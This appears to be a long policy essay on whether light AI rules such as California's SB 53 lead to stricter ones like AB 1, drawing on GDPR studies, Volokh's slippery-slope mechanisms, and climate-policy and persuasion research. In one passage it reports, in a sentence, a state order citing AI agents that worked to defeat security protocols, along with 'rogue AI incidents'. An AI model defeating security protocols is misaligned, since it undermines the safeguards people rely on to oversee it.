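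Neither a compute threshold nor a revenue threshold works well alone. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about 4.2 × 10²⁴, so both would fall below the compute threshold, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will also start to cover smaller companies. A revenue threshold protects them, but it lets a laboratory with billions in investment and few sales avoid the heavier duties. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a moving compute threshold that covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the time. This would stop the law from spreading to ordinary companies, but it would also exempt older models that might still be dangerous.

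Critics suspect that large developers want regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. OpenAI faced this charge in August 2026, when it asked California to require companies to monitor models during training. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements would push costs on to "smaller upstarts" and could form a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, while resisting state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura also allowed that the protections might be necessary.

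The charge that regulation protects incumbents does not fit SB 53 well. OpenAI lobbied against the law, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected the law to keep rivals out. The Future Society estimated that a much heavier set of duties would cost €1.4 million for a model costing about €2 billion, so any developer that could afford to train such a model could afford to comply. The cost of computing power is already a far higher barrier to entry. Light rules would protect incumbents only if legislators lowered or dropped the thresholds, or if large customers started demanding the same paperwork from every supplier.

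Stricter rules could more easily create a barrier that favors large companies. Levine expects the problem to appear in audits and impact assessments, where companies with large legal teams have the advantage. Banking is a cautionary example. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis and aimed mainly at Wall Street, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, according to research that Abiri cites. Yet about 90% of small banks also reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

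### What the GDPR did to investment, apps and data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use the personal data of people in the EU. Opponents of AI regulation often cite it, and economists have found that it imposed real costs.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American trend, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The study covers only the first months after the change. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison also overstates the total loss because it counts the European fall and the American rise together, although a European government worried about competitiveness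 would care about both.

For apps, the change was even larger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy. These results depend heavily on the timing of the change, because Google sells most apps worldwide and there was no similar market unaffected by the law to compare with.

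*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) made a cleaner comparison, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. It found that the GDPR caused EU companies to store 26% less data and process 15% less than comparable American companies. It calculated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the price of data.

There is also evidence that regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Small suppliers lost more than large ones such as Google. The number of suppliers the sites used had recovered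 by the end of 2018.

These are large effects for a law that many people saw as moderate, and they should make supporters of AI regulation cautious about promising that a rule will cost little. But the GDPR's costs differ in kind from those of a transparency duty. The GDPR restricts an input that companies use every day, so compliance costs rise with the amount of data a company handles. A duty to publish a safety framework costs about the same for a large model as for an even larger one, and it doesn't limit how much data or computing power the company uses.

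The GDPR also applies to organisations of nearly every size, and even to someone who makes a single app, while SB 53's heavier duties apply to a few large companies. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

A rule that raised the cost of computing power as much as the GDPR raised the cost of data would be expensive. For the largest model The Future Society considered, a 20% rise in hardware prices would add nearly €390 million, about 275 times the group's estimate of the compliance cost. Caps on training compute or licences with long waiting times might have costs on that scale. The GDPR studies are therefore a better guide to some of the stronger rules proposed than to the first, modest ones.

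### Lessons from environmental regulation

Economists have studied environmental rules for much longer than AI rules, and have found small average effects on competitiveness. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed the research and found that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy, but that these losses were small compared with ordinary fluctuations in production. The rules encouraged companies to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits did not appear large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

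The more optimistic view is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, that well-designed rules can prompt enough innovation to cover their own cost. Cohen and Tubb (2018) pooled results from 103 publications on environmental regulation and competitiveness. They found positive effects more likely for whole countries and regions than for the regulated firms and industries, so a country may gain from a rule while the companies that have to follow it lose. Abiri overstates this result by citing the meta-analysis as confirmation that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation".

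The comparison between factories and AI laboratories is imperfect, partly because a developer can sell its model across a border more easily than a steelmaker can ship steel. But many pollution rules require companies to buy equipment or change how they make things. If these rules have had only small effects on competitiveness in most industries, a duty to publish documents is unlikely to have a large one.

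### Can a rule be both cheap and a powerful precedent?

All of these replies treat the first rule as if it were the last. Many of its supporters hope that it won't be. If they are right that it makes the stronger rule more likely, a rational investor should lower the value of an AI company as soon as the first rule passes. The loss is simple to write down:

**expected loss today = precedent effect × loss from the stronger rule**

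If a developer is worth $100 billion, a stronger rule that reduces its value by 10% would cost its investors $10 billion in today's money. If the first rule makes that stronger rule 5 percentage points more likely (the precedent effect), investors take an expected loss of $500 million on the day the first rule passes. Compliance costs of $1.1 million a year forever are equivalent to about $11 million now, at a discount rate of 10%, so the expected loss is about 45 times the compliance cost. It is smaller than the compliance cost only if the precedent effect is less than about a tenth of a percentage point.

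Supporters therefore cannot say both that the first rule costs companies almost nothing and that it makes a costly stronger rule much more likely. They can consistently say that its compliance cost is trivial, that its expected cost is larger because it includes the chance of the stronger rule, and that the stronger rule would be worth it. The extra expected cost should not be counted separately when deciding whether to support the first rule, because the value assigned to the stronger rule should already include its harm to companies. But supporters do have to defend the stronger rule on its merits, and cannot rely on the first rule's low compliance cost.

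Investors might even gain if the first rule also reduces the chance of a larger loss. Suppose it raises the chance of the 10% loss by 5 percentage points but lowers the chance of a panicked ban, which would destroy 60% of the company's value, by 1 point. The first effect costs investors 0.5% of the company's value and the second saves them 0.6%, a net gain of 0.1%. A supporter who wants the drastic rule can't use this reply.

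Investors can also lose money without companies becoming less competitive. If the stronger rule is an international agreement that binds Chinese developers equally, American companies could lose value without falling behind. If it is a licensing law in one state, the expected loss could influence where companies build, because a data centre lasts for years and its owner has to guess what the rules will be later. The argument that companies will leave is much more convincing in that case than when it rests on the cost of publishing a framework.

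So far, capital has not visibly fled the United States. Private AI investment there was $109 billion in 2024, according to Abiri, and Stanford's 2026 report put it at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. These figures rule out little more than a large panic over light rules, because growth that fast could easily hide a loss of half a percent, which is all the example above predicts.

Opponents also have a consistency problem. To argue that a cheap disclosure law will drive investors away, they must believe that it makes much stricter rules more likely. If they instead think a light law would satisfy the public and ease the pressure on legislators, then by the same logic investors have a reason to welcome it.

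## How could a small rule make a stronger one more likely?

Supporters and opponents of light rules both tend to assume a precedent effect without explaining what would cause it. Volokh tried to explain it in the 2003 article, which covers any case where one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make another. Volokh wrote for readers who fear the later decision, but the analysis is just as useful to those who want it.

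Volokh thinks slippery slope arguments have earned their bad reputation because people who make them seldom explain how one step would lead to the next. His article therefore separates several mechanisms, and a given case may involve only one or two of them. In an earlier draft, Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. Police would know from the register whose homes to search, and the register might also give them legal grounds for a warrant.

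### When the first rule makes no difference

Suppose a legislature can choose no rule, a light rule or a strong rule, ordered by strictness. People have *single-peaked preferences* if they have one favourite and like the other options less the further they are from it. Someone who most wants either no rule or the strong rule therefore ranks the light rule second.

In an example from Volokh's draft, 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. The middle group can vote with the third group to install cameras, then with the first group to keep out face recognition, and it wins 70 to 30 both times.

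The result holds for any split of the voters. If preferences are single-peaked, only people who like the strong rule best prefer it to the light one, and they would also choose it over no rule. So the strong rule can never get more votes after the light rule passes than it would have got in a direct vote against no rule.

A small rule is unlikely to lead to a stronger one if preferences are single-peaked and voters and legislators are fully rational, with unlimited time for politics. Volokh calls this picture "often a sensible first-order approximation" in the summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, but thinks real politics departs from it often enough to matter. A small rule can make a stronger one more likely if it changes what the stronger rule would cost, what people believe or who has influence, or if enough people like the small rule less than either no rule or the stronger one.

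### How a stronger rule can pass in two steps

People may dislike the middle option most because they dislike laws that nobody enforces. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* gives the example of William Howard Taft, who opposed national Prohibition because it would be hard to enforce. Once it was law, Taft was willing to uphold harsh measures to enforce it, including warrantless wiretaps.

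A legislator could take the same view of AI. They might want no rule at all, but think that a rule companies can ignore is worse than a strict one because it burdens only the honest companies. Suppose that a quarter of voters think this way:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Strong rule | Light rule | No rule |
| 35% | Light rule | No rule | Strong rule |
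| 25% | No rule | Strong rule | Light rule |

In a direct vote, the strong rule loses to no rule by 60 to 40, but the light rule beats no rule by 75 to 25. The 25% who wanted no rule prefer the strong rule to the light one, so once the light rule is law, the strong rule beats it by 65 to 35 without anyone having changed their mind.

The 60% who prefer no rule to the strong one could still repeal it the next day by simple majority. The result lasts only if repeal is harder than enactment. In California, a governor who signed both rules could protect them by vetoing a repeal, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Volokh gets a similar result by assuming that any change to the law needs 55% of the vote. In that example, the strong rule would get only 50% in a direct vote, as would its repeal, but each of the two steps passes with 60%.

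The example depends on how the voters in the last row rank the light rule. If they all ranked it second instead of last, the strong rule would lose to it 40 to 60. But the strong rule still wins 51 to 49 if voters making up only 11 of the row's 25 points rank the light rule last.

This result also depends on the 35% in the middle row not looking ahead. They vote for the light rule and then get the outcome they like least. If they foresaw the second vote, they could join the 25% and defeat the light rule by 60 to 40, which is how the "slippery slope inefficiency" arises. In AI policy, such voters have had plenty of warning, because companies publicly opposed SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope.

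The case for AB 1, the bill to toughen SB 53, relies partly on people wanting to see a law enforced. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questions whether SB 53 required a report even of the Hugging Face attack. That might persuade someone who never cared much for SB 53 but thinks a reporting law should at least cover the year's best-known incident. Mowshowitz summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with "actual enforcement" and embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the companies.

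There is no sign yet that anyone who opposed SB 53 now supports AB 1 for this reason. If a gap in a definition leaves it unclear whether a company had to report an incident, failing to report it is also less provoking than openly defying the law.

### Making the next step cheaper

A first rule can also give a government information, tools, experience or legal powers that make the next rule cheaper to carry out. The draft returns to the street cameras, with different numbers, to show how this could change a vote. Suppose that 60% of the public like the idea of cameras with face recognition and another 20% want cameras only without it, but 30% of each group object to the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, while one for cameras alone passes with 56%. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs nothing extra, so all 60% who liked the idea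 vote for it.

In AI policy, the closest thing to a gun register is a duty to notify the government of large training runs. A cap on training compute would be hard to enforce if regulators didn't know which companies train large models or which computing clusters they use. A few years of notifications would give regulators much of this information, even though they couldn't fully check the reported figures.

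AB 1 shows how a first rule can save lawmakers some of the work of writing a stronger one. SB 53 already defines a frontier developer and a critical safety incident, and it requires companies to report these incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. AB 1 would keep this system but shorten the deadline for most reports from 15 days to 24 hours, and from 24 hours to one hour when lives are at imminent risk. It would also let the office issue emergency orders to contain an incident. The office is gaining expertise too, since Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, the November report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, now works there.

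However, AB 1 would change some of the definitions it takes from SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and identify large developers by whether they spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of by revenue. It would also require embedded evaluators, which SB 53 does not, so the state would have to work out how to choose and supervise them.

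Experience with a first rule can also make a stronger one less likely. Volokh notes that if a small school voucher programme fails completely, voters may become more sceptical of a large one. If SB 53 produced few useful reports, opponents could argue that California isn't ready to run a more demanding system. Singer and colleagues expect the state's early choices, such as how it sorts incident reports, to shape its approach for years.

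### Changing what people think is acceptable

People may take a law's existence as evidence that it is a good idea. Volokh's summary mentions the theory that bans on public smoking strengthen the norm against it even where authorities rarely enforce them. The same effect could make people more willing to accept further laws. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total ban on guns, hoped the US ban on assault weapons would have this effect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes him calling that ban "purely symbolic" and valuing it because it would "desensitize the public" before guns were confiscated.

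Governor Newsom drew a similar lesson from SB 53. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started work on stricter rules and declared that SB 53 and other technology laws prove that growth is "fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". Newsom had vetoed the much stricter SB 1047 two years earlier, so his attitude seems to have changed after experience with a light law.

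It is weak evidence, though. Newsom had an obvious reason to praise laws he had signed, and the same order also cites AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols and attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The lesson may also be wrong. AI companies may have kept growing under SB 53 because it required so little of them, in which case we can't infer from their growth what embedded evaluators or compute caps would do. Volokh recognizes that voters may misjudge the results of a first step in this way and support the next one by mistake.

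In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes, Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman focus on reasons more than attitudes. They start from the fact that political actions usually need a justification. Suppose legislators require companies to publish safety plans because the public shouldn't have to take the companies' word that they are careful. The same reason supports sending someone to check that the companies follow the plans. A legislator who wants to be consistent could therefore support the second rule without coming to like regulation any more than before.

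### Small changes that few people resist

Sometimes a first rule and its later extensions pass because each seems too small to fight over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* argues this happens when a law's opponents don't want to look extreme and its supporters don't mind. Extensions presented as closing a loophole are especially easy to accept.

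Changing a number in a law can look like this kind of small step. AB 1's compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and that difference determines whether the law covers some well-known models, including GPT-5, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI.

Small-change tolerance is an unlikely explanation for SB 53 itself. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned a narrower bill into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The companies noticed, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. Ordinary voters may have no time to follow small changes in AI law, but OpenAI and the trade groups pay people to do so. Small-change tolerance is therefore probably the least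 promising of Volokh's mechanisms for frontier AI, at least while the companies remain opposed.

### Changing who has influence

A law can change the balance of political power without changing anyone's mind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives an example in which half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half support it by 75 to 25, so 52.5% of all voters oppose the ban. If a safety-training requirement then deters new buyers and gun ownership falls to 40% of voters, 53% will support the ban, although neither group has changed its views. However, the remaining owners may fight harder because they feel embattled.

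More often, a law creates a group that would benefit from expanding it. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would make independent testing mandatory throughout a model's training, development and deployment. This would bring auditors a great deal of business, but they can hardly have caused the recommendations, because the two laws were only two months old.

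Agencies can gain from stronger rules as well. California's Department of Justice and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, are formally co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, the bill that could limit how fast AI capabilities advance. Mowshowitz says this kind of sponsorship happens only a handful of times a year. Bonta may want more power to act against AI companies, or he may believe the danger has grown.

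A company that already meets a costly standard may want the law to impose it on competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that it later endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews. This motive could explain both decisions. But if OpenAI now has a commercial interest in stricter rules, the Hugging Face incident probably did more than SB 53 to create it.

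### Political momentum

Even if a victory gives a movement no new members or money, it can make legislators think the movement is strong. Volokh points out that legislators rarely know how many votes a cause can deliver, so they take its recent wins as a clue to its support and avoid opposing it. In 1993, as Congress took up gun control, a New York Times editorial called the details of the legislation "less important than the momentum".

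SB 53 may have had this effect. Singer and colleagues report that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, whose legislators could see that the AI companies had failed to stop a bill in California, the companies' home state. SB 53's sponsors returned with AB 1, which the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, has co-authored. But legislators may also copy a law because copying saves work, which is closer to the cost mechanism. SB 53 was also an ambiguous victory, since legislators who followed the negotiations would have learned that the industry could get a bill weakened.

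Winning can even weaken a movement. Donations to anti-alcohol groups fell sharply after Prohibition began, partly because prominent supporters thought they had won. The National Rifle Association lost members after favorable results in the 1994 elections, although it had also raised its dues from $25 to $35. If donors who worry about AI decided that SB 53 was enough, its passage would make a stronger rule less likely.

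### Evidence for each mechanism

Because the mechanisms work differently, they should leave different traces in the historical record:

| Mechanism | Evidence that it is at work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to enforce the law | People who opposed the first rule support the stronger one because companies are evading the first | Only people who always wanted the stronger rule support it |
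| Lower cost | The stronger rule uses the first rule's definitions, data or staff, and legislators who called it impractical change their votes | The stronger rule needs new definitions and a new agency |
| Changed attitudes | Public support for the stronger rule rises more where the first rule is in force than in similar places without it | Support rises equally everywhere |
| Tolerance of small changes | Small amendments pass with little debate, and together amount to a rule the legislature once rejected | Opponents fight each amendment |
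| Political power | Groups that the first rule created or enriched campaign for the stronger one | The campaigners had the same influence and aims before the first rule |
| Political momentum | Legislators switch sides soon after a victory without changing their view of the policy, and drift back after a defeat | Legislators switch only after an accident or scandal |

Researchers who study policy sequencing in climate policy look for some of the same signs, especially falling costs and new interest groups.

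These signs can show that a mechanism was present, but not that the stronger rule would have failed without it. Volokh admits it is often hard to tell whether a later law would have passed anyway. The proper comparison is with what would have happened if the first rule had been defeated, and that defeat could also have helped the stronger rule. If legislators block a modest measure, an angry public may demand a drastic one.

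In AI, the strongest rival explanation is that alarming incidents caused the push for stricter rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the September order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek about California's December bills, also pointed to such incidents and to public trust that was "perhaps" at an all-time low. OpenAI endorsed a federal plan for outside reviews, the FRONTIER Act bill, although Congress had not first passed a light rule for frontier developers. At least some support for stricter regulation therefore grew without such a rule.

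An incident can make legislators want to act quickly, and a first rule gives them a law to amend, so the two can also work together. To separate their effects, one would compare places that faced the same incidents with and without a first rule, but places that adopted one may have been more inclined towards regulation all along. Close votes help with this problem, because a legislature that passed a light rule by one vote is probably much like one that rejected it by one vote. If legislatures that narrowly passed a light rule later adopt strict rules far more often than those that narrowly rejected one, the light rule probably helped.

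## Does a small step make people more willing to accept a larger one?

People who grant a small favour sometimes become more willing to grant a large one. But they often become less willing to support a costly policy when a milder one is available. The policy experiments are closer to the case of AI regulation, and they suggest that light rules are more likely to weaken support for stronger ones than to build it.

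### The foot in the door

The *foot-in-the-door effect* is the finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one later. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated it in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), with two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In one, a caller phoned women at home and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked each woman to let five or six men spend two hours going through her cupboards and listing her household products. In groups of only 36 women each, 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

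The other experiment produced a larger difference. A researcher went door to door asking people to display a three-inch sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, somebody else asked them to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. The large sign was accepted by 17% of people who had not been visited before and 76% of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request had been about keeping California beautiful. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who help once start to see themselves as helpful people. A legislator who voted for SB 53 might likewise start to see themselves as someone who regulates AI.

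Later research found a much weaker effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) pooled the experiments and got mixed results, with the small request sometimes making people less likely to agree to the large one. A second meta-analysis, *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree to the large request, that is a gap of roughly 17 percentage points between those who got the small request first and those who didn't, compared with 59 points in the lawn-sign experiment.

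The effect also requires the request to serve a good cause. A bill to make AI safer meets that condition for its supporters, but not for a legislator who thinks it will hold back useful technology. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies several psychological processes that can be involved, including a wish to be consistent, conformity, and *reactance*, which is resentment at being pushed. A wish to be consistent would increase support for a stronger rule, while reactance would reduce it.

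The 1984 meta-analysis also covers the reverse tactic, *door-in-the-face*, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then makes a smaller one. SB 53 looks like an example, since it followed Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047. But the tactic worked only when the smaller request came soon after the refusal, and California passed SB 53 about a year after the veto.

### Offering a mild policy beside a costly one

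A *nudge* is a policy that steers people without forcing them, such as signing customers up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. Six experiments published in 2019, with about 4,400 participants in total, tested whether nudges cause *crowding out*, in which a small measure reduces support for a larger one. In the climate experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt the larger measure, a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

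Some participants could choose the tax or nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In other versions, everyone decided on both policies, but the order varied between participants.

| Version of the experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support for the tax with the nudge available, or asked about first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 201 | 70% | 55% |
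| Repeat of the original | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, with the tax's costs spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out again | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs spelled out, nudge about pensions instead | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| One policy after the other | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| One after the other, alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

Chance could explain the two gaps of eight or nine points, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. Expressed as a correlation, the average effect in the climate experiments was about 0.15, in the opposite direction from the foot-in-the-door effect of 0.17.

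A nudge on an unrelated subject did not change support for the carbon tax, which rules out the simple explanation that people dislike adopting two policies at once. A pension nudge reduced support for higher social security contributions from 59% to 41%, so the effect isn't limited to climate policy. The effect also ran in only one direction, since people who decided on the carbon tax first supported the nudge just as much.

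The nudge crowded out support for the tax partly because people overrated the nudge. They judged it about as effective as the tax, or more so, although a carbon tax would reduce emissions far more. Even the policy school alumni overrated it. In the last experiment, 60% of people who had decided on the nudge first supported the tax. Support was 72% among those who had also read how little the nudge would achieve, and 73% among those who had also read that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither piece of information significantly changed support for the nudge.

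SB 53 could cause the same problem if voters overestimate what it does. Someone who believes it already stops companies from releasing dangerous models will see little need for AB 1. But publicity about SB 53's gaps, such as Bauer-Kahan's doubts about its reporting threshold, could have the same effect as the information about the nudge.

As a related remedy, Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 this way, but opponents of the stronger rule also hear that message.

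### Feeling that enough has been done

People may also lose interest in a strong policy because they feel they have already done their share. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government encouraged households to save electricity. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017) describes survey experiments based on this campaign, with more than 14,000 people. In the main survey, a randomly chosen half of the respondents ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken, and everyone said whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions.

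Those who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can* (2017). Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.

The foot-in-the-door effect would predict the opposite, since recalling one's own good deeds should strengthen the sense of being someone who cares. The people who filled in the checklist rated individual action as more important than government action, and energy and the environment as a lower national priority. The checklist's effect did not depend on political ideology.

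Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reported that people who were asked about only one easy action, such as recycling a single item in the past week, were slightly less inclined to support the tax, but the difference was not statistically significant. But agreeing that recycling is important reduced the likelihood of support by 15%, and this effect was largest among people who said they cared most about the environment. If AI policy works the same way, a first rule could reduce enthusiasm among the people most likely to campaign for a stronger one.

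Results from other experiments differ on how common this effect is. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, in which reading about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy. But *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support and can even increase it. Support fell only when the policy was described as putting the costs on individuals instead of industry.

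That condition helps supporters of AI regulation, because the direct costs of AB 1 would fall on a few large companies. It helps them less if customers expect higher prices or longer waits for new models.

### Rules that companies set for themselves

The closest parallel to light AI rules is an industry that adopts modest restrictions voluntarily to avoid stricter regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this strategy works on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants first gave their views on strict measures such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read that companies were acting voluntarily, and gave their views again.

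Under the voluntary measures, either half or all of the companies would use 30% or 70% recycled content in their containers. Modest measures reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most of all when the whole industry joined.

Malhotra (2019) estimated the size of the effect by simulating contests over regulation. With no voluntary action, the side that wanted strict rules won 68% of the time. That share fell to 16% when every company took part in a shallow measure, and to 4% when every company took part in a deep one. Companies therefore got most of the political benefit by acting together, even if they did little. These figures may be too high for real politics, partly because people who are asked the same question twice can infer that the researcher expects a different answer.

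Other experiments found that companies' voluntary changes can increase support for legislation, depending on people's political views. These experiments measured support for laws requiring the same practices that companies had just adopted, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter laws. Both results could apply to AI. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks may have made it easier to pass SB 53, which requires such frameworks, but they may also have made stricter laws seem unnecessary.

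SB 53 also covers every large frontier developer, and breadth of coverage mattered most in these experiments. A voter could easily conclude that the industry is now under control. But passing a law signals that the government considers the problem serious, and unlike a voluntary promise, a law lets officials penalise a company that breaks its commitments. The experiments on self-regulation can't show which impression would be stronger.

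### Swiss voters and higher carbon prices

The best survey evidence for a positive effect comes from Switzerland, which held a national vote on climate law on 13 June 2021. For *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,511 voters between 6 and 17 June. Policy sequencing means choosing early policies to remove obstacles to stricter later ones. Here the early policies were benefits, such as subsidies for renewable energy and tax cuts for electric cars.

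Montfort and colleagues used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people judge packages whose features vary at random. One package might aim to cut emissions by 60%, tax petrol at 0.28 francs a litre, leave meat untaxed and return most of the revenue to the public. Another might have a lower target, a higher petrol tax and no refund. Each person rated each package in four pairs on a five-point scale, which produced 12,088 ratings. Because the features vary independently, researchers can calculate how much each one raises or lowers support.

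The survey also found that people who said existing policies rewarding climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them personally were more supportive of higher carbon prices. People who lived near more charging stations for electric cars were also more supportive, but only of higher carbon prices on transport.

Those two findings are correlations, as Montfort and colleagues acknowledge, because the experiment randomised the packages but not people's experience of earlier policies. Someone who cares about the climate may be more likely both to respond to a subsidy and to support a carbon tax. Three other studies found that people who behave in environmentally friendly ways also tend to support environmental policy, probably because the same motivation drives both. But the link between seeing earlier policies as effective and supporting higher carbon prices was particularly clear among conservatives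 and people who did not see climate change as a pressing issue, for whom prior concern about the climate is a less obvious explanation.

Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to AI. Subsidies and charging stations make a later carbon tax easier to live with, but most voters wouldn't notice any benefit from a published safety framework. Even in climate policy, the earlier benefits weren't enough to pass the law in 2021, when 51.6% of voters rejected it. *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, a German survey experiment, found that moving from existing policies to more ambitious ones generally reduced support, especially when the description focused on a higher carbon price.

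### From survey answers to votes in a legislature

Public opinion is probably not the main obstacle to strict AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The same year, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation, found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or none at all. Support for the carbon tax fell by 18 points when people decided on the nudge first. If a first AI rule reduced support for a stronger one by the same amount, from 80% to 62%, a clear majority would remain.

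However, that majority might disappear in a campaign about costs. Support for the carbon tax fell from 72% to 46% when people were told how it would affect the price of heating and transport, a bigger fall than any the nudge caused. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but no harm to the respondent's own finances or job, which opponents of a cap on training compute would certainly bring up.

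Legislators also differ from people answering a survey. They negotiate with lobbyists and party leaders, they have to defend their votes, and some who pass the first rule will have left office before the stronger one comes up. They can also foresee the second request, whereas the women in Palo Alto did not know that the caller asking about soap would later ask to search their cupboards.

Still, two of the studies reached people close to government, and both found crowding out. More than half of the policy school alumni had held jobs influencing public policy, and the nudge reduced support for the tax in this group as well. Malhotra and colleagues got similar results with government officials. Expertise evidently doesn't protect people from the effect, although all the choices were hypothetical.

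A survey can measure only the part of the precedent effect that works through opinion. It could therefore find crowding out even when the overall precedent effect is positive, because the first rule may make the stronger one cheaper or give it powerful allies.

Nobody appears to have run the most relevant experiment on AI, in which researchers would tell a random half of participants about SB 53 and then ask everyone about AB 1. A third group could read about both SB 53 and its gaps, to test whether knowing the gaps removes any crowding out, as it did for the nudge. Legislators' staff would be better participants than the general public, since they help decide which bills their employers support.

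## Did mild climate policies lead to stricter ones?

Strict climate policies have usually followed milder ones, but nobody has shown how often the milder ones were the reason. Climate policy is still the best-studied example of the pattern, because dozens of countries have worked on the same problem for more than 20 years and researchers can measure how strict each country is by its carbon price, which is what it charges companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Most economists consider a carbon price the cheapest way to make deep cuts in emissions, but it is hard to pass. In the studies below, it is usually the stricter policy.

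### Four barriers to strict policy

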